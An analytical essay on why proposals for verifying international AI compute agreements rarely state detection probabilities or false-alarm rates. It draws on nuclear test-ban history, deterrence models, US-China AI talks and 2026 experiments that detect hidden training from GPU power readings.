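Researchers already estimate other quantities. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' data for later checks would add about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model, and that one cryptographic method of proving what a model computed would take around 500,000 times as much computing power as running the model normally. Scher and Thiergart judge that developers could probably design and test one version of a FlexHEG in less than two years. It seems odd that researchers can estimate how long an unbuilt device will take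 to develop but can't offer even a wide range for how well it will work.

A decent reply to this is that storage costs don't depend on whether someone wants the estimate to be wrong, whereas a detection probability may fall sharply once a capable opponent studies the device. Tests of the parts are also less informative when an attacker can choose which part to attack.

A number without good evidence could also do harm. Baker and colleagues decline to define "large-scale" computing more precisely than thousands of chips over several months, partly because a sharper definition "could misleadingly suggest" that a specific quantity was known to matter. Their worry is about a detection threshold, but it applies at least as strongly to a detection probability. If a respected report gave a detection probability of 90%, officials would repeat it without the caveats, and a government might accept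 an agreement because it believed it had protection that it didn't have.

The lack of measurements is a good argument against giving a single unsupported figure, but a weaker one against giving a range with its assumptions attached. An author could say that six layers, each catching half of violations, would together catch between 50% and 98%, depending on how often they miss the same violations. Nobody would mistake this for a measurement, and it would show researchers that shared weaknesses deserve more of their attention. For some subgoals, an honest range might run from almost nothing to almost everything, which would still be useful for a government to know.

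The worry about false authority applies even less to targets. A target is the rate that equipment must reach before a government will rely on it, not the rate it achieved in a trial. Shavit's 90% was a target, so he could state it before anyone had tested his scheme.

A detector's intended and measured false-alarm rates can differ widely even in a simple experiment. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, set an alarm at a level that 5% of his calibration recordings of permitted work would exceed. In separate test recordings, made the day before the calibration recordings, false alarms occurred in 0.6% of recordings of a chip generating text and 0.1% of recordings of an idle chip. The difference favoured the verifier, but the experiment used one chip, and nobody was trying to fool the detector.

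Testers also need a target before they can plan a trial. To show with 95% confidence that a device catches more than half of a certain kind of violation, they could run five independent trials and require it to catch all five. Showing that it catches more than 90% would take 29 trials without a miss, and more than 99% would take 299. A lack of measurements may explain why authors don't report error rates, but it can't explain why so few say what rates they would accept.

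## The view that the number is for negotiators to settle

An author who doesn't state acceptable error rates may think governments should choose them. How much risk of undetected cheating a country should accept is a political question, and engineers have no special authority to answer it. People sometimes confuse this with the claim that a vague standard is useful in itself because it leaves room to bargain, leaves cheaters unsure of their chances of being caught, and gives an agreement's opponents no figure to attack. The two claims are independent, and the case for leaving the choice to governments is much stronger.

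### Why engineers can't choose the acceptable risk

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, write that political actors will have to decide how much certainty they want, given what it costs in time, money and security. They imagine a perfect verification system that covers 80% of a prover's hardware. Whether the other 20% is tolerable depends, they argue, on why the states wanted the agreement. (The 80% isn't a detection probability, since a cheat would simply use the uncovered hardware.)

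A simple model of deterrence shows why the answer varies. Suppose that a covert adversary gains G from a violation that nobody notices and loses L if the verifier catches it. On average, cheating doesn't pay if the detection probability p satisfies

p > G / (G + L).

If the cheat would lose four times as much from discovery (L) as it would gain from the violation (G), a detection probability just above 20% is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the verifier needs more than 90%. Engineers can't measure either quantity, because L depends on how other governments would respond to a violation and G depends on how much the cheat values a lead in AI. The model also leaves out the harm a successful violation does to everyone else, which a government would want to count.

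*Proving the Negative* (2026), by Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, describes an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set size. Neither would have to stop developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks both might want this if a small lead would soon disappear. If a large enough lead gave a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader would have little reason to take part. In the model, such an advantage would be a very large G, which pushes the required detection probability toward 100%. Two governments with identical sensors could therefore reasonably demand different probabilities because they disagree about the future of AI.

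### Three inspections or seven

Daley's main historical example is a dispute from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, each number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty the government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

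The two governments also disagreed about what an inspection was. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, the Americans thought promises to disarm were empty without adequate control. The Soviet Union regarded attempts to verify military activities without disarmament as close to espionage, so each extra visit that reassured the Americans was a further disadvantage to the Soviets.

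How much protection the four extra visits would have added depends on how many doubtful tremors there were. The table shows the chance of exposing at least one test, assuming that a state secretly carries out five tests a year, that inspectors pick doubtful tremors at random, and that a visit to a real test site always produces proof.

| Doubtful tremors a year, including the five tests | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
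|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28% | 55% |
| 100 | 14% | 31% |
| 200 | 7% | 16% |

The tremor counts are invented, and real inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first. But in this example, halving the number of doubtful tremors improves detection about as much as raising the number of inspections from three to seven. Better seismographs could therefore have helped Washington as much as winning the argument over inspections. Three and seven were chosen for political reasons, but a government needed an estimate from seismologists to know what risk it was accepting.

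Moscow could have used the same estimate to work out how often inspectors would visit innocent sites. With 100 doubtful tremors, on average between six and seven of the seven visits would be to the sites of earthquakes. A government that suspected the inspectors of spying would care about that figure at least as much as about the detection probability.

The two sides failed to agree on a comprehensive ban because they disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language as well as the numbers. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections.

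### Muffled explosions

Another issue in the test-ban debate was cavity decoupling, a possible way to cheat by setting off a bomb inside an underground cavity large enough to weaken the signal sent through the surrounding rock. If the cavity made the signal ten times weaker, a network that could just detect a one-kiloton explosion would miss muffled explosions of up to roughly ten kilotons.

The effect was real, but how much it mattered in practice depended on geology, on how well the cheat could build the cavity and contain the explosion, and on what other evidence the project would leave. Opponents of a ban could assume that everything would go well for the cheat and call any remaining chance of evasion unacceptable, while supporters could point to the difficulty of the project and the consequences of discovery.

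Small differences in such assumptions can change the result a lot. Suppose the cheat must find suitable rock, dig the cavity unnoticed and contain the explosion, and each step succeeds or fails independently. The whole plan works 86% of the time if each step has a 95% chance of success, but only 34% of the time if each has a 70% chance. Both sides in such a dispute can cite genuine physics, and Daley argues that neither side's preferred standard follows from the science alone.

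He takes this lesson from Gallagher (1999), in *The politics of verification*, a history of test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. In his account of her work, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions by showing what instruments can detect, what evasion would cost and how often alarms would be false. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Gallagher finds that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that made stable agreement harder.

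A journal article with the same main title, *The politics of verification* (1993), is harsher about the opponents of a test ban. It argues that they misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then falsely treated these as a fatal flaw. It also argues that adequate verification was feasible, and that the main obstacle was that several US administrations were unwilling to face the underlying policy question. If so, the opponents' real objection was to the ban, and a better detection probability might not have satisfied them.

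### A standard that left out the probability

In the 1980s, American officials said that a treaty had to meet the standard of "effective verification." In 1988, the Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

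This definition includes two of the four parts of a detection goal, both in words rather than numbers. "Militarily significant" is a detection threshold, and "in time to respond" is a detection time. The definition omits the other two parts, a detection probability and a false-alarm rate. Read literally, the standard requires the United States to catch every significant violation. No real system can guarantee that, so in practice someone had to decide how high a detection probability was enough.

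The INF Treaty is good evidence that states can accept an agreement without including a detection probability in their public standard. Harack and colleagues write that the treaty's negotiators achieved rather high certainty through years of detailed work and a tight focus on one kind of activity. Even then, one difficulty was telling apart very similar missiles when the treaty covered only one of them.

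An AI verifier would have a harder version of this problem. The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, so inspecting them wouldn't show which they were doing. Years of negotiation could help specify what the verifier should look for, but they couldn't show how often the verifier would find it.

### What negotiators would still need to know

Politicians can choose a level of risk only if someone tells them what the options are. Harack and colleagues are hopeful that states could set the level of certainty quite finely, because they could adjust many verification tools. But to judge whether a concession is worth making, a negotiator needs to know how adjusting a tool would change the detection probability and the false-alarm rate.

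Shavit's founding scheme gives negotiators a useful formula for the number of inspections needed to reach any detection probability, so Shavit didn't have to decide which probability was right for the United States or China. A government could compare the inspection workloads for different probabilities and choose one.

The claim that acceptable risk is political therefore excuses authors from recommending a rate, but not from describing the choices.

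An author can also make a political judgment without stating a number. Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them. Their answer for regulating data center computations is "no" if states tried it today and "yes" if states first made five years of serious effort. These approximate ratings are useful, but they depend on a judgment about how much certainty deserves a "yes", and a government with a stricter standard might give a different answer. If the standard were a number, the government could at least see where it disagreed.

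A better defence of omitting the numbers is that detection probabilities depend on access, which only negotiators can grant. To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, a verifier might ask for chip inventories, records of how heavily the chips were used and samples of network traffic. Daley points out that this information could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its security services.

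He argues that this can start a feedback loop:

1. A state that fears espionage restricts what the verifier may see.
2. The verifier is left with more doubt about compliance.
3. Domestic critics on the verifier's side use the doubt to demand a higher standard.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the inspected state more afraid of espionage.

Better analysis software could make the inspected state less willing to provide data. Software that finds more violations in a set of records may also extract more secrets from them, and a rival could store the records and analyse them years later with better tools. Daley wants designers to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what the verifier collected and kept. He calls this property "filterability", and accepts that nobody yet knows whether it's achievable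 for AI training against a hostile state.

If he is right, researchers can't give governments a single detection probability for an AI agreement, because the figure would change with the terms. They could still give one for each set of terms. For example, tests might show a 50% detection probability when inspectors saw only a site's power use and 90% when they also sampled its network traffic, with the same false-alarm rate. Negotiators could then decide whether the extra 40 percentage points were worth the risk of exposing secrets through the network data.

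### Whether vagueness helps

Some people might prefer that nobody state a number at all. In 1963, once both governments had named a figure, any compromise was a visible concession. A phrase such as "adequate inspection" might have let both sign and reassure their own critics. States with different attitudes to risk can agree on words that each interprets differently.

But this can postpone the dispute until the first alarm. The parties would then have to decide whether the evidence was strong enough while one was accusing the other of cheating, which would make it harder to agree on a standard of proof. An AI agreement might also leave them little time, since a large training run can finish in a few months. If the parties disagree over a number instead, they can see how far apart they are, and they might be able to trade a higher detection probability for, say, a higher threshold.

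The case for vagueness is stronger when a cheat could exploit knowing an instrument's exact limit. Suppose a verifier's power meters detect any secret job on 10,000 or more chips and miss anything smaller. A cheat who knows this can safely use 9,999. Another cheat knows only that the limit is somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 chips, with every value equally likely, and will accept at most a 10% chance of discovery. That cheat can use only about 1,900 chips, so keeping the limit secret has reduced the violation by about four-fifths with the same meters.

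The benefit of silence lasts only while a potential cheat is unsure what the verifier can detect. A state might learn the real limit by spying, or by trying small violations that it could pass off as accidents. It might also guess that a verifier with an excellent system would advertise it, and so take silence as a sign of weakness.

Random inspection needs much less secrecy. A company that knows Shavit's verifier has a 90% chance of catching it still doesn't know which chips the inspector will pick. In general, a verifier can publish how reliably it aims to catch a violation of a given size and keep the details of its methods secret, as the IAEA does. This may not be safe for every instrument, but that only justifies withholding the sensitivities of those instruments, not the whole detection goal.

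The remaining argument for vagueness is that a stated figure gives opponents something to attack. If a proposal claimed a 90% detection probability, they could reply that one violation in ten would escape. The test-ban debates give this worry some support, since opponents used ordinary measurement uncertainty to argue against any agreement.

Daley draws nearly the opposite lesson. If nobody has said how much verification would be good enough, an opponent can treat every imaginable way to cheat as proof that an agreement is unverifiable, and can ask for more each time the technology improves. He expects some objections to AI agreements to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements" and others to expose real defects.

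He therefore wants researchers to test verification systems against threat models the parties agreed on beforehand, with disclosed funding, independent replication and confidence intervals. Some of this work could be public. For more sensitive tests, a panel with security clearance or the trust of both sides would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and uncertainty ranges.

Suppose such a panel reported that a system would catch between 60% and 80% of violations of a certain size. A senator who wanted 99% wouldn't be satisfied, but would have to name that figure and explain why anything less was dangerous. If a later version reached 99%, a demand for 99.9% would be easier to recognise as new.

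Daley doesn't think this would take the politics out of verification, and it would fail if the parties distrusted the panel. The test-ban history also shows that opponents can misrepresent uncertainties that experts understand well. Even so, supporters can hold opponents to a published range, which they can't do with a vague statement.

Researchers have given other reasons for omitting figures. Daley leaves the level of certainty to governments because it's a political choice, as do Harack and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart leave the threshold open because nobody can give a firm answer yet. Baker and colleagues fear that too precise a definition would mislead. None of these reasons depends on vagueness being useful in a negotiation. However, an author who withheld a number to help negotiators might prefer not to announce it, so authors' stated motives are only weak evidence.

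### What the United States and China are discussing

A simpler objection to treating the missing detection probabilities as a diplomatic compromise is that negotiators aren't yet discussing a compute agreement. As of December 2026, the talks between Washington and Beijing have publicly dealt with warnings and general principles, and the agendas described by officials and news outlets don't include a limit on AI compute.

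The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the United States and China held their first high-level discussion of AI dangers in Woodside, California, in 2023. When officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China tends to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two sides still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

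Talks resumed in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. The first meeting of the new dialogue was part of the September trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the wider forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected it to meet again by November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 dated the next round to 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

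Even the incident channel had no public reporting threshold in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of what would count as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 listed the definition of "major risk", deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them among the likely subjects of the November dialogue. The lack of a threshold therefore looks more like unfinished work than a decision to stay vague.

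The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November is a better example of how vagueness might help. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they still have to decide which military actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Leaving these questions open may have made the understanding easier to reach, but it would also make it hard for either side to show that the other had broken it.

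Washington is restricting Chinese access to compute without Beijing's agreement. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the administration moved that same week to tighten scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate.

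Researchers can still prepare figures for a later negotiation. Daley wants national or unofficial groups to start testing what verification systems can detect, what secrets they leak and how quickly they give warning, before governments settle into fixed positions. The scientists who developed monitoring for the nuclear test ban worked this way for two decades, though he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Error rates from tests on ordinary commercial chips could be a good thing to share first.

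## The view that no one has agreed what must be caught

Before researchers can measure a detection probability or governments can bargain over it, someone has to specify who might cheat and how. Proposals may omit these probabilities because the field has not agreed on such a threat model.

The proposals do largely agree on who the cheat would be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes well-resourced states, Baker and colleagues judged each mechanism against a highly motivated major government, and Shavit wanted his scheme to withstand government hackers. The proposals differ on what the cheat would do, and they contain little about what it would gain or lose.

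### Different proposals, different violations

Shavit set out to catch large training runs that break agreed rules. Scher and Thiergart also considered a run spread over many small sites, and a rule about safety tests. A state could break the testing rule without any forbidden training, by submitting a safer model than the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart chose their example rules mainly to illustrate verification methods. An ideal agreement might instead require international approval of the case that a system is safe, but they thought AI safety research was too immature for them to analyse such a requirement, so they used training compute as a stand-in.

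Baker and colleagues cover any rule about measurable properties of models, data and code. Their examples include pausing work on a model whose risks are unmanageable, restricting models built for military use, and sharing access to a developer's best model. A developer would break the sharing rule by secretly keeping a better model than the one it shares.

Koopmanschap and Barten worry most about hidden data centers. They compare eight proposals, and for two of them they list no method of finding hidden capacity. Nobody could calculate those two proposals' chance of finding a secret data center, because neither includes a way to look for one.

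*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya worries most about a state that runs an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud or a covert influence campaign. He doubts that totals such as a model's training FLOP would reveal much about whether a state was following rules against such uses.

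The choice of rule also determines which checks matter. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration, an 80% chance of catching an undeclared job on declared chips, and a 20% chance of finding hidden chips. Baker and colleagues explain that a cap on how many chips a state may own requires only the search for hidden chips, so the detection probability for that rule would be 20%. A promise to run a particular job requires only a check that the declaration is true, so the detection probability would be 95% with the same equipment and inspectors.

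### One inspection plan against several violations

The sampling formula in Shavit's paper can show how much the choice of violation affects the chance of detection. If a company has 100,000 registered H100s, a verifier must inspect 1,090 of them a month to have a 90% chance of catching an illegal run the size of Chinchilla. The table keeps that inspection rate fixed and changes only the violation. Each run lasts 30 days, and its size is the amount of computing beyond the legal limit.

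| Violation | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| One run of 10^25 FLOP | Above 99.9% |
| One run of 5.76×10^23 FLOP, the size of Chinchilla | 90% |
| The same run shared equally by five such companies, only one of which the verifier inspects | 37% |
| One run a hundredth of that size | 2% |
| A permitted model put to a forbidden use | 0% |
| Any run on unregistered chips | 0% |

The plan can't detect a forbidden use because the chips' snapshots record a model's weights but not the questions people ask it. An inspector would find an approved model on the chip and see nothing wrong. Shavit suggests that snapshots could help check deployed models too, but they would only show which model was running.

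Many small training runs are harder to place in the table because whether they break the agreement depends on what the parties meant to limit, which inspections cannot settle. If the agreement limits each run separately, a company could legally do ten runs, even if the resulting models together gave it the advantage that the agreement was meant to prevent. If the agreement limits the total, the ten runs are a violation, and a verifier would need to add up the company's work across runs.

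Averaging the detection probabilities for different violations wouldn't produce a useful overall figure, because the average depends on how likely a cheater is to choose each violation. A rational cheater who knew the plan would choose a violation that the plan never detects. Unless the parties agree which violations the plan has to cover, a critic can always name another with a detection probability of zero.

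### How much cheating would matter

Cankaya's proposed system would record the data passing through a data center's network and give the verifier only fingerprints of it. The verifier could then demand that the prover submit a random sample of the original records to a secure facility for checking. Cankaya wants any evasion to be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

He doesn't say how small that is. He calls his threat-model section "under-developed" and asks readers what scale of evasion would be consequential. He asks whether a state would need several secret training runs to defeat an agreed slowdown, and how large they would have to be. He raises the same questions about running finished models and about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

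The detection probability of a sampling system depends heavily on what must be caught. Suppose the verifier audits one job in every 1,000 at random and recognises every forbidden job it audits. A state that runs 100 forbidden jobs has a 10% chance of being caught. With 1,000 jobs the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.99%. An influence campaign might need 10,000 jobs, but a few dozen might be enough to help someone make a weapon, and this sampling rate would probably miss them.

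There may be no natural point at which evasion starts to matter. Baker and colleagues note that a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time, and slightly less computing tends to produce a slightly worse model. The parties would have to choose a threshold and revise it as training became more efficient.

One way to avoid choosing among violations is to design for the one that is hardest to catch. Cankaya argues that a system able to catch forbidden uses of an approved model could also catch unapproved models and secret training, if it checks declared work by rerunning it. This is a sensible way to design equipment for monitored sites, but detecting a hidden data center is a different problem because it would have no monitoring equipment.

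A threat model also has to specify what the cheater can find out in advance. Cankaya points out that a state could build a copy of the verification equipment, rehearse in secret, and then use only the methods that had worked reliably. Suppose testers try ten evasion methods and the equipment catches nine. A company that picks one of the ten blindly has a 90% chance of being caught, but a state that has rehearsed will pick the tenth and escape. Cankaya still thinks evasion would be difficult, because the state would have to get past every layer of defence at once, on every attempt.

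### What it takes to deter a covert adversary

The idea of a covert adversary comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied how parties who distrust each other can compute something together without revealing their private data. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that a dishonest party would follow the rules while trying to learn secrets, or that it would do anything. Protection against the first kind was efficient but weak, and protection against the second was often too inefficient to use.

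Aumann and Lindell proposed the covert adversary as a middle case. They gave each protocol a "deterrence factor", the minimum probability that the honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat. If the factor is 50% and a party cheats one time in ten, the honest parties will catch it in at least 5% of all runs.

Raising the detection probability takes a known amount of extra work. In one protocol, one party prepares several encrypted versions of a calculation, and the other opens all but one to check them. With three versions and a matching precaution for the inputs, the detection probability is 50%. With ten of each, it is about 90%.

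They could state these numbers because they had an exact definition of cheating. A party cheats if it achieves something that would be impossible if a trusted outsider did the whole calculation. AI verification has no comparable definition that covers a secret training run, a misused model and a hidden data center.

Cankaya applies the idea to an AI agreement. In his version, cheating is deterred when the detection probability multiplied by the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain, or

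p × L > G.

If a violation is worth 10 to the cheat and the loss from being caught is 50, the verifier needs a detection probability above 20% to deter it. If the loss is only 12, the required probability rises to more than 83%, even though the monitoring problem is the same.

This version assumes that a cheater keeps its gain even when caught. The earlier condition, p > G/(G + L), is easier to meet because it assumes that a cheater loses the gain when caught. Aumann and Lindell draw a similar distinction between a protocol in which a detected cheater still learns the other parties' secrets and a stricter one in which it learns nothing. The table gives the required detection probability for a gain of 10.

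| Cost of being caught | The cheat keeps its gain | The cheat loses its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 17% |
| 12 | 83% | 45% |
| 8 | No probability is high enough | 56% |

Which column applies depends partly on when the verifier detects the training run. If the run has already ended, the verifier may be unable to make the cheat give up the model, since a copy of the weights is easy to hide. Shavit's 30-day deadline starts when the run ends, so the cheat would often keep its gain. He notes that a verifier could catch a run before it finished by setting a lower threshold and inspecting chips continually, but this would take more inspections.

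Nobody has set the penalties. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, from sanctions and export controls to cyber or military attacks, but leave enforcement outside their study. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only the technical side and also leave penalties to others. The difference between a brief export ban and a military strike is surely greater than the difference between 12 and 50, so the required detection probability could be almost anything.

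The required detection probability also depends on how likely the other parties are to impose the penalty. Suppose cheating brings a gain of 10 that the cheat could keep even if caught. A penalty of 50 imposed only half the time deters as much as a penalty of 25, so the required detection probability rises from 20% to 40%. A penalty of 12 imposed half the time would not outweigh the gain even if detection were certain.

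### Cheating or a fault

Governments might hesitate to punish an apparent violation because they can't be sure it was real. Suppose a fingerprint doesn't match the record it should have come from. The prover may have altered the record, but a cosmic ray could have changed a bit in memory, or the checking software could have mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

Missed violations and false alarms both do more damage when the verifier can't tell cheating from malfunction. A cheat who expects to pass off an anomaly as a malfunction has less reason to fear detection. But Cankaya expects false alarms to destroy the agreement quickly if the verifier treats every malfunction as deliberate. He cites the overconfident American assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning about escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

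The covert-adversary model avoids the problem by assumption. Aumann and Lindell require a protocol to have only a negligible chance of accusing an honest party, because otherwise a real cheater could blame an error in the protocol. A mathematical protocol can meet this requirement, but meeting it is much harder in a data center with thousands of chips that sometimes fail.

They did have to deal with one ordinary fault, the computer crash. Under their definitions, a party that stops halfway through may count as cheating, even if it is honest and its computer crashed. They reply that an honest party can save its work to disk and resume, so a crash is a poor excuse for stopping. They also offer a stricter definition under which stopping never counts as cheating, though it can make protocols less efficient.

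An AI agreement could use a similar rule and require provers to keep their records safe. Losing a record would then be a breach even if the prover was hiding nothing. This would make alarms easier to interpret, but it would punish honest companies for bad storage, so the parties would need to know how often records are lost by accident.

The verifier may also know that someone cheated without knowing who. A forbidden job on a rented cluster could be the work of the customer, the cloud company or the government behind them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since they should notice cheating sooner than an international verifier would. A government's report on a company would then be evidence of the company's guilt, while a failure to report would raise suspicions about the government itself.

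### What follows an alarm

The same false-alarm rate can be trivial or intolerable, depending on what the verifier does next. Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence:

1. **Clarification.** The verifier asks the prover to explain, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those used in arms control.
2. **Focused investigation.** The verifier inspects more chips, jobs or staff at the suspicious site.
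3. **More intrusive checks.** The prover lets the verifier's tests reveal more than a yes or no, or eventually lets inspectors read its code.
4. **A precautionary pause.** The prover turns off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
5. **Partial penalties.** The other parties impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability.

Fifty false alarms a year would be a nuisance if each led only to a letter, but if each shut down 10,000 H100s for a week, they would waste 84 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that Baker and colleagues assume in a separate calculation, this would cost about $168 million. A pause would also stop violations only on declared clusters, so a state with a hidden data center could comply and keep cheating.

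Partial penalties are meant to stop a cheat from dividing a large violation into many ambiguous ones, but they also fall on honest parties. Suppose a compliant state faces 20 checks a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and every alarm brings a quarter of the full penalty of 50. The state would lose an average of 12.5 a year, more than the 10 it could have gained from one undetected violation, so it might reasonably refuse to join.

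False alarms weaken deterrence as well. If every alarm brings the full penalty and f is the false-alarm rate, an honest party can expect to lose f × L. A cheat that keeps its gain can expect to lose p × L and gain G. Honesty therefore pays only if

(p − f) × L > G.

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required detection probability from 20% to 25%. With a loss of 12, it raises it from 83% to 88%. An investigation that cleared nearly all innocent parties but few guilty ones would bring these figures back down.

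Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure that always ends by finding either a technical error or malice. He also wants them to test the equipment before deployment to learn which false alarms are typical and why they occur. Baker and colleagues expect a focused investigation to resolve an ambiguity "at least partly", which seems more realistic. An agreement would then need a rule for cases that remain unclear, and any overall false-alarm rate would depend on that rule.

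### Stating several scenarios

Shavit did the calculations in 2023 despite this lack of agreement, covering six sizes of training run and three sizes of chip stock. A government that cares about only one size of run can ignore the results for the others.

Other authors could do the same without waiting for an agreed threat model. They could consider four violations: a large run, a set of smaller runs, a forbidden use and a hidden data center. Trying each at three sizes, with a cheater who can rehearse and with one who can't, gives 24 cases. For each case, they could give a detection probability or a range, along with the false-alarm rate and the response to an alarm they assumed.

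Authors might choose cases that make their own schemes look good. Including at least one case for each of the four subgoals of Baker and colleagues would make this harder, because anyone proposing a scheme that ignored hidden chips would have to report a detection probability of zero for that case. The results would also show which disagreements about the threat mattered.

The lack of an agreed threat model is a good reason not to give a single detection probability for a whole agreement. It also explains why authors hesitate to set a required detection probability, which depends on penalties that governments haven't chosen. But an author can still choose a violation and estimate the chance of catching it. For a system like Cankaya's, the sampling part of that estimate takes one line of arithmetic. Estimating how often an audit would recognise a forbidden job is harder and would require testing.

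## What experiments have measured so far

Some of that testing has begun, at least for declared chips. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published detection probabilities and false-alarm rates for several kinds of check, without an agreement in force or any government's cooperation. The best checks caught nearly every attempt at cheating, but the researchers made those attempts themselves. Most of the hardware tests used a single chip, and the false-alarm rates come from only hours of recording.

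### Recognising training on one chip

A chip training a model repeatedly runs data forward through the network, works backward to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights. During inference, when the model answers users' questions, the chip only runs data forward. These steps draw power differently, so a verifier may be able to recognise training from power use without seeing the data or the model.

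Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect hidden training from readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power and temperature. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, about 117 chip-hours in total, and fitted a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. On runs not used to fit it, the classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

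Over five rounds, researchers disguised training in new ways and refitted the classifier to catch the disguises, producing 20 families of evasion. To simulate an unforeseen evasion, they tested each family on a classifier fitted without it. Detection stayed at 90% or more for 15 of the 20 families, but accuracy on the hardest cases ranged from 43% to 87%.

These readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a state could forge them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that secure hardware would prevent this. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead used a current probe, which the verifier could own, clamped around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training,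 inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data.

The 97% figure is the share of recordings classified correctly, not a detection probability. It includes permitted work that the classifier correctly recognised, and it depends on the mix of recordings. Training made up 55% of them, so a classifier that labelled every recording as training would have scored 55% with a false-alarm rate of 100%.

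Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When they fitted the classifier without the disguise being tested, it detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98%. However, they designed that rule after seeing how the fourth disguise worked, so 48–88% is a better guide to how well the classifier would detect a disguise they had not seen.

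### Learning only what is allowed

Kimpson tried the opposite approach, which he calls a signature check. He trained his detector only on recordings of permitted activities, and it flags anything that looks different, so the verifier doesn't have to predict how someone might cheat. He made 62 runs totaling 23.4 hours on one H200, using a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted activities were processing prompts, generating text and idling.

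His statistical test, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the recordings at random. A five-second window that is isolated after only a few splits is unlike the permitted work and gets a high score. The test flagged at least 99.9% of windows of disguised training across five kinds of disguise.

To measure how quickly a verifier would notice training, Kimpson ran the detector continuously over a day of recordings in which he had hidden bursts of training, from five seconds to four minutes long, among permitted inference. The detector scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five successive windows had high scores. It caught all 188 bursts that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of three seconds. The total includes 47 bursts that began when an alarm was already on, but the median delay excludes them.

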